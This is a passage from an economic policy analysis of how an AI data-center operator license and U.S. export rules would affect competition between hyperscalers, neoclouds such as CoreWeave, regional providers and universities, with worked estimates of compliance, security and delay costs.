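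CoreWeave has paid for its growth mostly with outside funding. Net interest cost it $846 million in the quarter, or 23% of revenue, and it lost $709 million. Without the interest it would have roughly broken even. It plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company ruled out such debt for now in November, and quotes an analyst calling it "a structurally challenged business".

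Customers have begun to fill the gap. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expects about $9 billion in prepayments. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, contrasts this with Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which can fund construction with cash from their existing businesses.

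### Capacity without independence

A neocloud that depends on a hyperscaler for its revenue is a weak rival to it. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus CoreWeave filed before going public in 2025. CoreWeave has since found other large customers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean 2026) reports that in the September 2026 quarter, CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue, and the largest customer of Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, provided 33%. The companies' filings identify these customers only by letter, so they don't show whether each is a hyperscaler or an AI developer.

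If Microsoft rents a neocloud's chips and rents them out again, Microsoft still chooses the final customer and sets the price. The neocloud has added capacity to the market, but that capacity helps Microsoft compete. Amazon and Google lose some of their hold over Anthropic, however, when Anthropic rents directly from a neocloud. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in such deals, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). These deals are the best evidence that neoclouds are becoming real alternatives for frontier work.

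Even then, the neocloud may rely on a competitor or a supplier in other ways. measuredai, in *Neoclouds*, reports that Nvidia and Google guarantee the rent on buildings that neoclouds occupy. As of March 2026, CoreWeave was due to deliver its backlog from 49 data centers, essentially all of them leased. To meet a license condition on physical security, it might need a landlord to rebuild the entrance.

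GlobalData analysts warn, in a report summarized by Gibson, that help from suppliers also spreads risk. Nvidia's support makes it easier for neoclouds to borrow, but if demand for AI slowed, chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all lose money at once. The hyperscalers would lose money too, though they have income from other businesses.

### Developers with their own data centers

AI developers are also becoming operators. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only developer outside a large technology company that owned most of the compute it used. xAI first built its data centers for its own models, but SpaceX has since started renting some of that capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX now has a larger share of cloud revenue than CoreWeave, making it the strongest new competitor to the hyperscalers on Synergy's list.

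Anthropic and OpenAI may also come to own some of their compute. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026, and Park describes a $15 billion financing package for a site in Hubbard, Texas, that would supply Anthropic with compute. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

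A developer that owns its chips would presumably need an operator license and could probably afford one. But it would be a poor substitute for a neocloud for other developers, because it can take back its spare capacity whenever it needs more compute for its own models.

### What limits entry today

Very few companies train frontier models, even though none of them needed a license to do so. The most obvious reason is money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so a modest site of 100 megawatts could cost $5 billion. The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. Hutcheson (2026) disagrees in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, arguing from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near future. Both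 may be right about different companies, because lenders will back a building that Anthropic has promised to fill, but an unknown operator with no such promise is a much worse risk.

Hyperscalers have advantages in getting chips. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that hyperscalers pay less per chip than the average customer. Google and Amazon can also use accelerators they design themselves. But these advantages give Nvidia a reason to support the neoclouds, which buy its chips and do not design competing ones.

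Even Nvidia cannot make as many chips as it wants. Three companies make nearly all of the very fast stacked memory that an accelerator needs, and a factory has to package that memory tightly together with the processor. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists slow grid connections and shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment among the things holding back data centers, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. The agency found that the projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and it does not expect all of them to go ahead.

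Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for this purpose, more than 90 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of that capacity may never come online. Building a private power station spares a newcomer a long delay but adds another large cost, so it only helps companies that can borrow.

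Lenders want a customer to sign a long contract before they pay for a data center, and customers want to know that the operator will have chips and electricity on time. Meanwhile, the biggest customers are committing their budgets years ahead. In *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. By the time a new operator opens in 2028, both companies may have already chosen their suppliers.

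Ordinary cloud customers are tied to their providers for different reasons. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which completed an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It blamed technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and objected to Microsoft's terms for running its software on competitors' clouds. The authority's inquiry group recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under newer powers that would let the authority set rules for each company.

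The British findings apply less well to frontier training. OpenAI already divides its work among several operators, and a customer spending billions can negotiate over a transfer fee. The findings are more relevant to regional providers, whose customers are mostly ordinary businesses that may have years of data and software on Amazon's systems.

### Would a license make any difference?

If money, chips and electricity already decide who can compete, a license might add very little to the barriers facing companies that have not yet entered the market. A security inspection is irrelevant to a company that cannot raise $5 billion. But a handful of companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, have found customers and chips despite those barriers. For them, a license would be a new condition on a business that already has little room for error.

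The existing barriers could also make the license more harmful. Lenders to a neocloud rely on its customer contracts for repayment, and a regulator that can close the data center can stop those payments. CoreWeave now pays interest at a rate of about $3.4 billion a year. If this risk led lenders to charge it a tenth more, it would pay about $340 million more a year, far more than the $10 million a year assumed for fixed compliance costs in an earlier example. Companies that build mainly with their own cash would be affected much less. A license could instead lower borrowing costs if it reassured lenders, as a bank's charter may reassure its depositors. Nobody has measured which effect is more likely.

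It is also uncertain how the hyperscalers' share of cloud revenue would change without a license. Their share fell two points in the past year, to 61%. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be 51% in five years, and a license that held it at 61% would have entrenched them by ten points. But their share rose by a point a year in the two years before that, and if that growth resumed, it would reach 66% in five years without any license. One year's decline is not enough evidence to choose between these projections, especially since the figures cover the whole cloud and not only AI.

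The neoclouds' contracts are a reason to expect the hyperscalers to lose more share, but the neoclouds' debts make this less certain. GlobalData points out that a backlog is not cash, and that CoreWeave and its peers may be unable to deliver if lenders pull back. It expects neoclouds without strong backing to merge or sell themselves, possibly to hyperscalers, and to do so sooner if the coming share offerings by Nscale and Lambda go badly. If a license took effect during these sales, the hyperscalers' share could jump within a year or two for unrelated reasons, and critics would probably blame the license.

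## What compliance would cost operators of different sizes

CoreWeave spends nearly a quarter of its revenue on interest, so it has little money to spare for compliance. Whether a license would put it at a disadvantage against Amazon depends on both the total cost of compliance and how that cost grows with company size.

An operator pays some costs once, such as designing a program to check its customers. It pays others every year however much it sells, such as reviewing that program and certifying it to the government. It also pays something for each customer it checks. If it spreads the one-time costs over several years, adds them to the yearly fixed costs and checks every customer once a year, then:

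cost as a share of revenue = (fixed cost ÷ revenue) + (cost per check ÷ revenue per customer)

Only the fixed part of compliance costs favors large operators. The burden of customer checks depends on how much each customer spends rather than on the operator's size. A $39 check would be negligible on a $1 billion contract, but it would take more than a third of the revenue from a customer who pays $100 a year.

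A company can replace a cost per customer with a fixed cost. A hyperscaler might spend several million dollars, which it can easily afford, on software that checks customers automatically. A company with 300 new customers a year will probably keep checking them by hand.

### The Commerce Department's estimate

The fullest official estimate comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's proposed rule on customer identification. The bureau multiplied the hours it expected each task to take by the hourly pay of the people doing it. It doubled average wages to cover benefits and overhead, which gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. It estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost about $39.

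For a company that had to do every task, the bureau's figures come to:

| Task | When the company pays | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Once | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Designing the identification program | Once | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Instructing foreign resellers | Once | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Updating the program | Yearly | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to the government | Yearly | $1,729 | $3,617 |
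| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | Yearly | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Checking 100 or 1,000 new customers | Per customer | $3,894 | $38,940 |

Such a company would spend about $27,000 at the start, then $11,000 to $54,000 a year in fixed costs, plus the cost of the checks. The yearly costs are not completely fixed, because the bureau assumed that more complicated businesses would need longer and more frequent updates.

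To get a yearly total for the industry, the bureau spread the one-time costs over ten years, as if each company had borrowed the money at 3% or 7% interest. It then multiplied by the number of companies, using a low count of 25, the main American cloud providers, and a high count of 1,837, which added every telecommunications reseller in the country. The bureau thought most of those resellers probably didn't resell cloud services. The total came to between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

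The lowest total averages about $11,000 per company and the highest about $93,000. The lower average is less than the table implies because the bureau assumed that some of the 25 providers already had a suitable program and that most had no foreign resellers. The highest total is more than 600 times the lowest, but the cost per company varies only about ninefold, because most of the range in totals comes from uncertainty about how many companies the rule would cover.

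Fixed costs make up almost 60% of the high estimate and over 70% of the low one, so the rule would have favored large companies somewhat. But even at $93,000 a year, a hosting company with $20 million in revenue would spend less than 0.5% of it on compliance.

The estimate's main weakness is that it covers only managers' and lawyers' time, with nothing for engineers, software or an outside identity-checking service. The bureau also assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which may suit a neocloud but is far too low for Amazon. A hyperscaler with a million new accounts would pay $39 million for the checks alone, though that is only 0.04% of $100 billion in revenue.

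### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared the $39 check with a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such checks. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish it. At those prices, reviewing 1,000 new customers a year would cost $500,000 to $4.5 million, or 2.5% to 22.5% of the $20 million host's revenue.

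A bank's review has to assess whether the customer might be laundering money as well as establish who the customer is, so the bank figures are probably too high for most cloud customers. The 20-minute figure is probably too low for a company with a complicated ownership structure. Neither figure matters much for a neocloud that signs five large customers a year, because even at the banks' highest price it would spend $22,500 a year.

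The coalition's estimate of the setup cost matters more for competition between large and small companies. One unnamed member thought a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to start an identification program, over a hundred times the $9,440 that the bureau allowed for designing one. The coalition said most providers' sign-up systems collect only billing information. A provider would have to hire an identity-checking company, rebuild its sign-up process around that company's service, and store the documents securely.

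This explanation is plausible, and it covers the costs that the bureau left out. But the coalition wanted the department to withdraw the rule, and it published no breakdown of the $1 million. It was also describing a company that sells to strangers through a website. A neocloud that negotiates each frontier contract in person has no such system to rebuild, although it would still have to keep the records safe.

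The coalition also thought the bureau had counted too few companies. Because the proposal covered ordinary hosting as well as AI, it might apply to a census category of 17,000 companies. If each paid $93,000 a year, the total would be about $1.6 billion, though a license for large AI data centers would not apply to most of them.

Other business groups agreed with the coalition without adding numbers. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called customer identification "cost prohibitive, particularly for new market entrants and small businesses". The software industry association SIIA also expected higher costs, especially for small and medium-sized companies. The Chamber's members include global cloud companies, which have no obvious reason to defend their smaller rivals, so its opposition is weak evidence that at least some large providers didn't see the rule as an advantage.

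Several measures could lower the fixed cost. The bureau would have let one provider adopt another's identification program, which could save most of the design work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" in which providers might earn an exemption from the identification requirement by cooperating to prevent abuse. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), policy researchers at Georgetown University who supported customer identification, suggested that the government build a web portal for the yearly certifications. Each measure would help small companies most, if they could join a consortium without giving their customer lists to competitors.

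### Security

Customer identification would probably be one of the cheaper requirements of an operator license. Security is likely to be the expensive one, because the operator would have to protect both its buildings and the model weights inside them.

In a 2024 report, the research organization RAND argued that if AI advanced quickly, protecting model weights adequately would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. The report covers 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A Level 1 system can resist amateurs, Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 is for a developer that a powerful state has made a top target. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a conference talk, that most frontier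 developers were finishing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what Level 5 might involve. The network handling the model would have no connection to the internet. The weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and only approved, digitally signed software could run there. Builders would follow the rules for rooms that hold American intelligence secrets, with controlled double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio signals. Staff vetting would have five levels, and even people with the highest clearance could not enter the most sensitive areas alone.

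An operator with twice as many racks of chips pays roughly twice as much for shielded enclosures. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* similarly estimates ordinary building costs by the megawatt and adds 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. If shielding added a few percent in the same way, the hyperscalers would gain little from their size.

Each building needs its own guards and secure entrances, so these cost less for an operator with a few huge sites than for one with many small ones. CoreWeave's 49 data centers could put it at a disadvantage. The draft also limits how much data can leave an enclave over a network, so larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. An operator with one campus would then have a big advantage over one with the same number of chips spread across five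 towns, although Google would also be less free to combine sites.

The costs of designing the system and running the vetting program depend much less on the number of chips, so larger operators would have an advantage here. These costs are high partly because operators have no ready-made standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training, which leaves operators either to treat their sites as ordinary data centers or to invent their own controls. A good public standard would spare each company some of that work, so the standard that comes with a license could reduce one of a newcomer's fixed costs while the license added others.

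Chip design is a harder problem for small operators. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server, which they say current commercial chips can't fully do. They advise organizations to influence chip makers early, since such features take years to develop. Google and Amazon can build the features into their own chips, while a neocloud has to persuade Nvidia to add them. Once Nvidia does, all its customers benefit.

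Timing may favor a newcomer. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that adding security to a finished data center costs more than including it from the start. Microsoft has many older buildings, while a neocloud that opens in 2028 could choose one designed to meet the rules. But if the standard appeared after the neocloud had signed its lease, the company would have to ask its landlord for expensive changes, and its chips might sit idle in the meantime.

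No one appears to have published a cost per operator for any of RAND's five levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that closing the gaps would need substantial investment in equipment, staff and buildings, and that some measures would take years. An essay from the think tank IFP comes closest to a price, with "tens of billions in funding" for full-scale Level 5 data centers. An ordinary one-gigawatt data center can already cost $50 billion, so this figure doesn't show how much the extra security would add. IFP also wants the government to own the Level 5 data centers, in which case private operators would not have to pay the full cost.

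RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could use proven technology to build Level 5 sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. They would be almost useless to a developer that wants to experiment with new training software every day, so requiring Level 5 for training could drive away an operator's customers as well as raise its costs.

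A license could well stop at Level 3 or 4 instead. Developers also have reasons to protect their weights and may already pay for security through their contracts with operators. The license adds only the cost of measures that customers wouldn't otherwise have bought. IAPS expects private companies to spend too little on security because they don't bear all the harm from a theft, so a license would probably add some cost, at least at the higher levels.

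### Reports, audits and fees

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in further duties. Companies would first tell the government about large data centers and training runs. Later, operators of the largest data centers would give auditors continuous, anonymized reports on how customers used the chips, and auditors might inspect the chips for tampering.

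The first reports should be cheap. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that reporting a foreign customer's large training run would take 20 minutes on average, which may be right when the customer has declared the run and the operator only has to fill in a form. But the coalition objected that providers couldn't see what customers were running and didn't employ people who could judge a model's abilities. If the regulator expected operators to investigate, they would need specialists, and a neocloud might need nearly as many as Microsoft.

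The cost of an audit would depend on how the regulator designed it. Inspecting a sample of chips in each building would cost more for a company with more buildings. Reviewing the security plan is closer to a fixed cost, because a plan for two sites can take almost as long to read as a plan for twenty. If one auditor could satisfy both the regulator and customers, small operators would save the most.

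The government would have complete control over the license fee. A flat fee of $1 million a year would be a fixed cost. A fee of $10 per accelerator would raise the same amount from an operator with 100,000 accelerators and ten times as much from one with a million. A regulator worried about entrenchment could therefore charge per accelerator to keep the fee from contributing to it, even if it couldn't do much about the other fixed costs.

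### A worked comparison

The table shows costs as a share of one year's revenue in three hypothetical cases. The first is a one-time license setup cost of $1 million, the coalition member's figure. The second is a security cost of $100 million, an invented figure. The third is the same $100 million plus costs that grow in line with revenue, such as shielding for each rack.

| Cost in the first year | Host with $20 million in revenue | Neocloud with $5 billion | Hyperscaler with $100 billion |
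|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| $100 million | 500% | 2% | 0.1% |
| $100 million plus 2% of revenue | 502% | 4% | 2.1% |

A $1 million compliance cost would hurt the host badly, at 5% of its $20 million revenue, but would matter little to the neocloud. However, a license with a high threshold wouldn't apply to the host. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour around the clock, it brings in about $17,500 a year, so the host could have at most about 1,100 accelerators. The threshold in the 2024 Senate bill is equivalent to about 100,000.

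A $100 million cost would put the host out of business and give the hyperscaler an advantage of 1.9 percentage points over the neocloud. The extra 2% of revenue makes the license much more expensive for both, but the gap between them stays at 1.9 points. Counting the whole cost of security would therefore overstate the hyperscaler's advantage.

The gap would also be temporary if the $100 million were a one-time cost. Spread over ten years at 7% interest, using the bureau's method, it comes to about $13 million a year, or 0.27% of the neocloud's revenue. A lasting gap of one percentage point between the neocloud and the hyperscaler would require fixed costs of about $53 million every year, more than 500 times the bureau's highest average for customer identification. Security at the upper levels could conceivably cost that much, but identification almost certainly couldn't.

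Compliance would be a greater burden for newer neoclouds. An operator that had just reached 100,000 accelerators would earn about $1.75 billion a year by renting them out at $2 an hour each, and compliance costs of $53 million would take 3% of that revenue. The operator would also have to pay many of these costs before it had its first customer.

Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a company with thin profits. CoreWeave made a profit before interest of roughly $137 million in the third quarter of 2026, less than 4% of its revenue. A fixed cost of $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter, would have taken almost a fifth of that profit. Delays could cost more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

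### Universities

A university computing center usually can't recover a new cost by raising prices, because most of its researchers don't pay for computing time. If a center with a yearly budget of $20 million had to spend $1 million on compliance, it would probably have to run fewer jobs or wait longer to replace its chips.

Its users would also be unusually expensive to check relative to the little money they bring in. Many are foreign students, visiting researchers or collaborators who work abroad. If 1,000 new foreign users joined each year, checking them at 20 minutes each would take one employee about two months and cost $39,000. At the lowest price in the bank survey, the checks would cost $500,000. The lower figure is more believable for a university's own students and staff, since other offices have already seen their passports and visas, but the center may know an outside collaborator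 only through a professor's recommendation.

It is unclear how far the 2024 proposal would have applied to such users. The definition quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition included "complimentary" services, so a university that gave free computing time to outsiders might have counted as a provider. The bureau declined to exempt small providers and didn't treat universities separately in its estimates. No university appears to have published its own estimate of the proposal's cost.

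Universities have experience with the bureau's other rules. The research university association COGR (2024) commented on new export controls for advanced technologies. After the bureau extended some controls to affiliates of listed foreign organizations in September 2025, COGR and two other associations wrote that their members took the bureau's requirements seriously. That experience gives a university some of the skills it would need to check who owns an outside partner. But the staff with those skills often serve the whole campus, not just the computing center.

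Record-keeping could also be difficult. When the government proposed rules for reporting cyberattacks, the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE (2024) and other groups raised concerns about what institutions would have to report and which records they would have to keep. They asked for a clearer framework that both the agency and institutions could use. An operator license would add another set of reports, perhaps on some of the same incidents.

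High-level security would conflict with the way academics share a cluster. Hundreds of research groups may use the same machine, log in from other institutions and install their own software. A Level 5 system would allow almost none of this. A center could set aside a closed section for sensitive work, but would then have to spread the fixed cost over a few projects.

A university whose own cluster fell below the threshold could still face some of the duties as a customer. If it rented accelerators from Amazon and divided them among its laboratories, it would look much like a reseller, and Amazon might ask it to identify every student who used the accelerators.

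## Whether approval and delay favor large operators more than cost does

An operator can budget for lawyers and guards much more easily than for a licensing decision that might take one month or twelve, or end in refusal. A newcomer waiting for its first license has no licensed site to earn money from. The wait favors large operators if officials answer them sooner or if they can afford to wait longer, and the design of the process affects both.

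The closest real case is the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a week before President Biden left office (BIS 2025). The rule controlled the sale of advanced accelerators abroad, so an American company didn't need permission to run a data center in the United States. But it offered data-center operators a trusted status that resembled an operator license. Operators had to meet entry criteria and security requirements, report regularly and allow inspections, and the bureau could withdraw the status.

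### Countries and caps

Under the rule, a chip's score was its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The caps below are converted from the rule's units into H100-equivalents using that score.

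| Destination | Treatment of large chip purchases |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Britain | No license needed for companies based in these countries |
| Most other countries, such as Malaysia, India and Singapore | Presumed approval until the country reached about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, then refusal |
| China, Russia and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumed refusal |

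A country in the middle group could double its cap by giving the U.S. government security assurances. A customer there could also buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license.

Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, costing about $1 billion, could use up a whole country's cap. Where companies share a cap, a slow decision can shut a provider out as well as delay it. If officials approved one provider in March and another in June, there might be nothing left for the second.

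### Trusted status

Operators could avoid the country caps by becoming "validated end users", who could import chips for approved data centers without a separate license for each purchase. The rule offered two versions of this status:

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Operators based in the United States or a partner country | Operators based almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries |
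| Where it applied | Most of the world | One country per approval |
| Limit on size | At most 25% of the operator's compute outside the partner group and 7% in any one country there; American operators had to keep half at home | About 40,000 H100-equivalents per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Target for a decision | 30 days from a complete application | None given |
| Extra conditions | None beyond the published list | Possible, depending on the country's risks |
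| Customer list | Not required | Required |

A hyperscaler could therefore get one quick approval for most of the world, while a Malaysian provider needed a separate approval for each country. Malaysia's government might also have to reach an agreement with Washington first, and the provider could do little to speed that up.

The limits on universal status also favored large companies, because they were percentages of a company's total computing power. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 7% limit would have let it put about 350,000 in Malaysia. CoreWeave, with a little under 800,000, could have put about 55,000 there, and a neocloud with 100,000 could have put only 7,000. An American neocloud that wanted a bigger site could still have applied for national status, but its application would not have had the 30-day target.

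Both versions required operators to meet the security standard for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal approval program for cloud services. An outside assessor had to certify this every year. Operators also had to vet staff, keep windows out of server areas and store frontier model weights on devices that no other organization used. The hyperscalers already had FedRAMP High approval for some of their services.

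The rule accepted either a "demonstrated track record" or a "credible plan" for meeting the standards, so lacking a record did not automatically put a newcomer at a disadvantage. However, officials checking for foreign influence had to consider the applicant's financial viability, which could have counted against a heavily indebted neocloud.

An owner that could not certify every requirement itself had to name the other companies involved in its operations and get written assurances from them. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own trusted status. A neocloud in a leased building might have had to wait for its landlord's paperwork as well as its own.

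Trusted status also required a unanimous vote by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, though a majority could remove it, according to the procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. Requiring unanimity can turn small doubts about a newcomer into a large disadvantage. Suppose each department independently has a 99% chance of approving a well-known company and a 90% chance of approving a new one. The well-known company would succeed 96% of the time and the new one only 66%. The real gap would probably be smaller because departments talk to each other, but a single doubtful department could still block an applicant.

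Refusal had milder consequences than it would under an operator license. A company that failed to get trusted status could still apply for ordinary export licenses and keep running the chips it had. Under an operator license, a refusal could keep the whole data center closed.

### The expected winners and losers

Patel and colleagues wrote that the rule was clearly designed to favor Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and over neoclouds from the middle group of countries. They called the result "effectively regulatory capture". They expected the hyperscalers to get universal status fairly easily and stay well within its limits, because most of their data centers were already in the United States or partner countries.

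Their evidence is stronger on who would benefit from the rule than on who controlled it. The hyperscalers also did not get everything they might have wanted. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would take it to the limit there, and in February 2025 Microsoft publicly urged the Trump administration to relax the rule.

According to the same analysis, CoreWeave, Nebius and most other large neoclouds would probably be unaffected because they could expand in partner countries and get licenses elsewhere, while Oracle, a much larger company, would probably lose the most because its foreign plans far exceeded the limits. Where a company was based and where it planned to build apparently mattered at least as much as its size. Regional providers in the middle group had the least room to adapt.

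Oracle and Nvidia objected to the rule in January 2025. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued that it would shrink the market for American technology companies and hand business to Chinese competitors. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and would control how companies sold their products worldwide. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they could still be right about the risk of delay.

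The argument for trusted status was that one approval could replace many separate licenses. Three months before the Diffusion rule, BIS (2024) created a data-center version to make exports "quick and reliable" for operators it had already approved. A small company might benefit more from this than Amazon would, if it could get approved. Patel and colleagues thought coordinating four departments might make the approval process slower than some applicants hoped. They also pointed out that a company could use up its license-free allowance while waiting and then be turned down.

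Nobody can measure which side was right because the Trump administration stopped BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) just before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule set that deadline at May 15, 2025 and gave companies until January 2026 to meet its main security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would write a replacement.

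### The rules that followed

The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it was unclear whether parts of the old rule that had restated earlier guidance still applied.

A much broader draft from March 2026 would have required companies almost anywhere in the world to get American approval before buying AI accelerators, according to the trade publication Capacity's *Washington* (2026). Purchases of up to 1,000 GB300s, roughly 3,800 H100-equivalents, would have gone through a fairly simple review. A company that wanted a larger cluster would have needed clearance before applying for a license, and might have had to disclose its business model or let American officials visit the site.

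The draft's tiers would have let small buyers avoid the longest process, but a neocloud planning a frontier cluster would have faced the same two stages as Microsoft. Capacity reported that the American hyperscalers would have needed licenses too, and warned that reviews could lengthen waits for chips, which were already months long. The draft does not appear to have taken effect.

The rule BIS published on November 19, 2026 was narrower. It formally rescinded most of the Diffusion rule and introduced two license requirements that affect data-center operators.

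One license requirement concerns renting chips to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, or owned by companies based there. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that American export controls had not stopped data centers abroad from giving these customers remote access. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center, or a group of linked data centers, will provide such customers with more than about 760 H100-equivalents in total. That is less than 1% of the 100,000 accelerators implied by the 2024 Senate bill, so the requirement can easily apply to a regional provider with one large Chinese customer.

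The other license requirement applies to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users with American headquarters, although their suppliers still have to report the shipments. Amazon and CoreWeave can therefore both avoid this license in Malaysia, but a Malaysian provider cannot, and presumably neither can Amsterdam-based Nebius. The exclusion gives the hyperscalers an advantage over regional providers but not over American neoclouds.

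Data centers that already served the restricted customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". U.S. export regulations generally give officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, not counting some delays, such as time spent waiting for more information. A data center that applied on the first day could therefore reach its deadline without a decision.

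Applicants may also find it hard to tell whose judgment matters. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

Early reactions suggest investors expect the rule to hurt the region's data-center industry. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow its growth. Singapore's government is still studying the effects (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*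 (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian engineering contractor, fell by as much as 19% on November 17. A one-day fall in a contractor's shares is weak evidence about competition between operators, because investors could be expecting fewer new buildings for hyperscalers as well as for local companies.

There is very little evidence of how officials have divided approvals between large and small clouds. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) noted that BIS had not publicly named any trusted data-center operators when it began its program for them, and no later list appears to show a split by size. A few licenses are public. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had received licenses to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates, and the Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.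 G42 and Humain are not hyperscalers, but they have strong government backing. These cases don't show how long an ordinary neocloud would wait, or how many smaller applicants officials refused.

### The cost of a six-month wait

Suppose a neocloud borrows $300 million at 10% a year to buy 10,000 accelerators, which it expects to last five years. The chips arrive on time but stand idle for six months because the company has no license:

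interest = $300 million × 10% × ½ year = $15 million

depreciation = ($300 million ÷ 5 years) × ½ year = $30 million

The total loss is $45 million, or 15% of the price of the chips. The neocloud would lose about $39 million on CoreWeave's own figures, with $14 million in interest and $25 million in depreciation. CoreWeave sold bonds at 9.25% in May 2025 and depreciates its servers over six years.

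The depreciation figure is based on the assumption that chips lose value as they age, whether or not anyone uses them. This is mostly true if newer chips keep pushing rents down. But if chips stayed scarce and the company could rent them out for an extra six months at the end of their life, it would recover part of the $30 million.

An operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose ten times as much, or $450 million. Fixed costs of $53 million a year would put a neocloud with $5 billion in revenue one percentage point behind a hyperscaler, and the $450 million loss equals more than eight years of those costs. If officials delay only newcomers, the delay could easily matter more than all their spending on compliance.

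If everyone waits equally long, the difference is much smaller. A hyperscaler borrowing at 5% would lose $37.5 million on the same 10,000 chips, only $7.5 million less than the neocloud. The hyperscaler's main advantage is that it can send the chips to another building that already has a license. A new neocloud may have no other building, and it would still owe interest on its loans.

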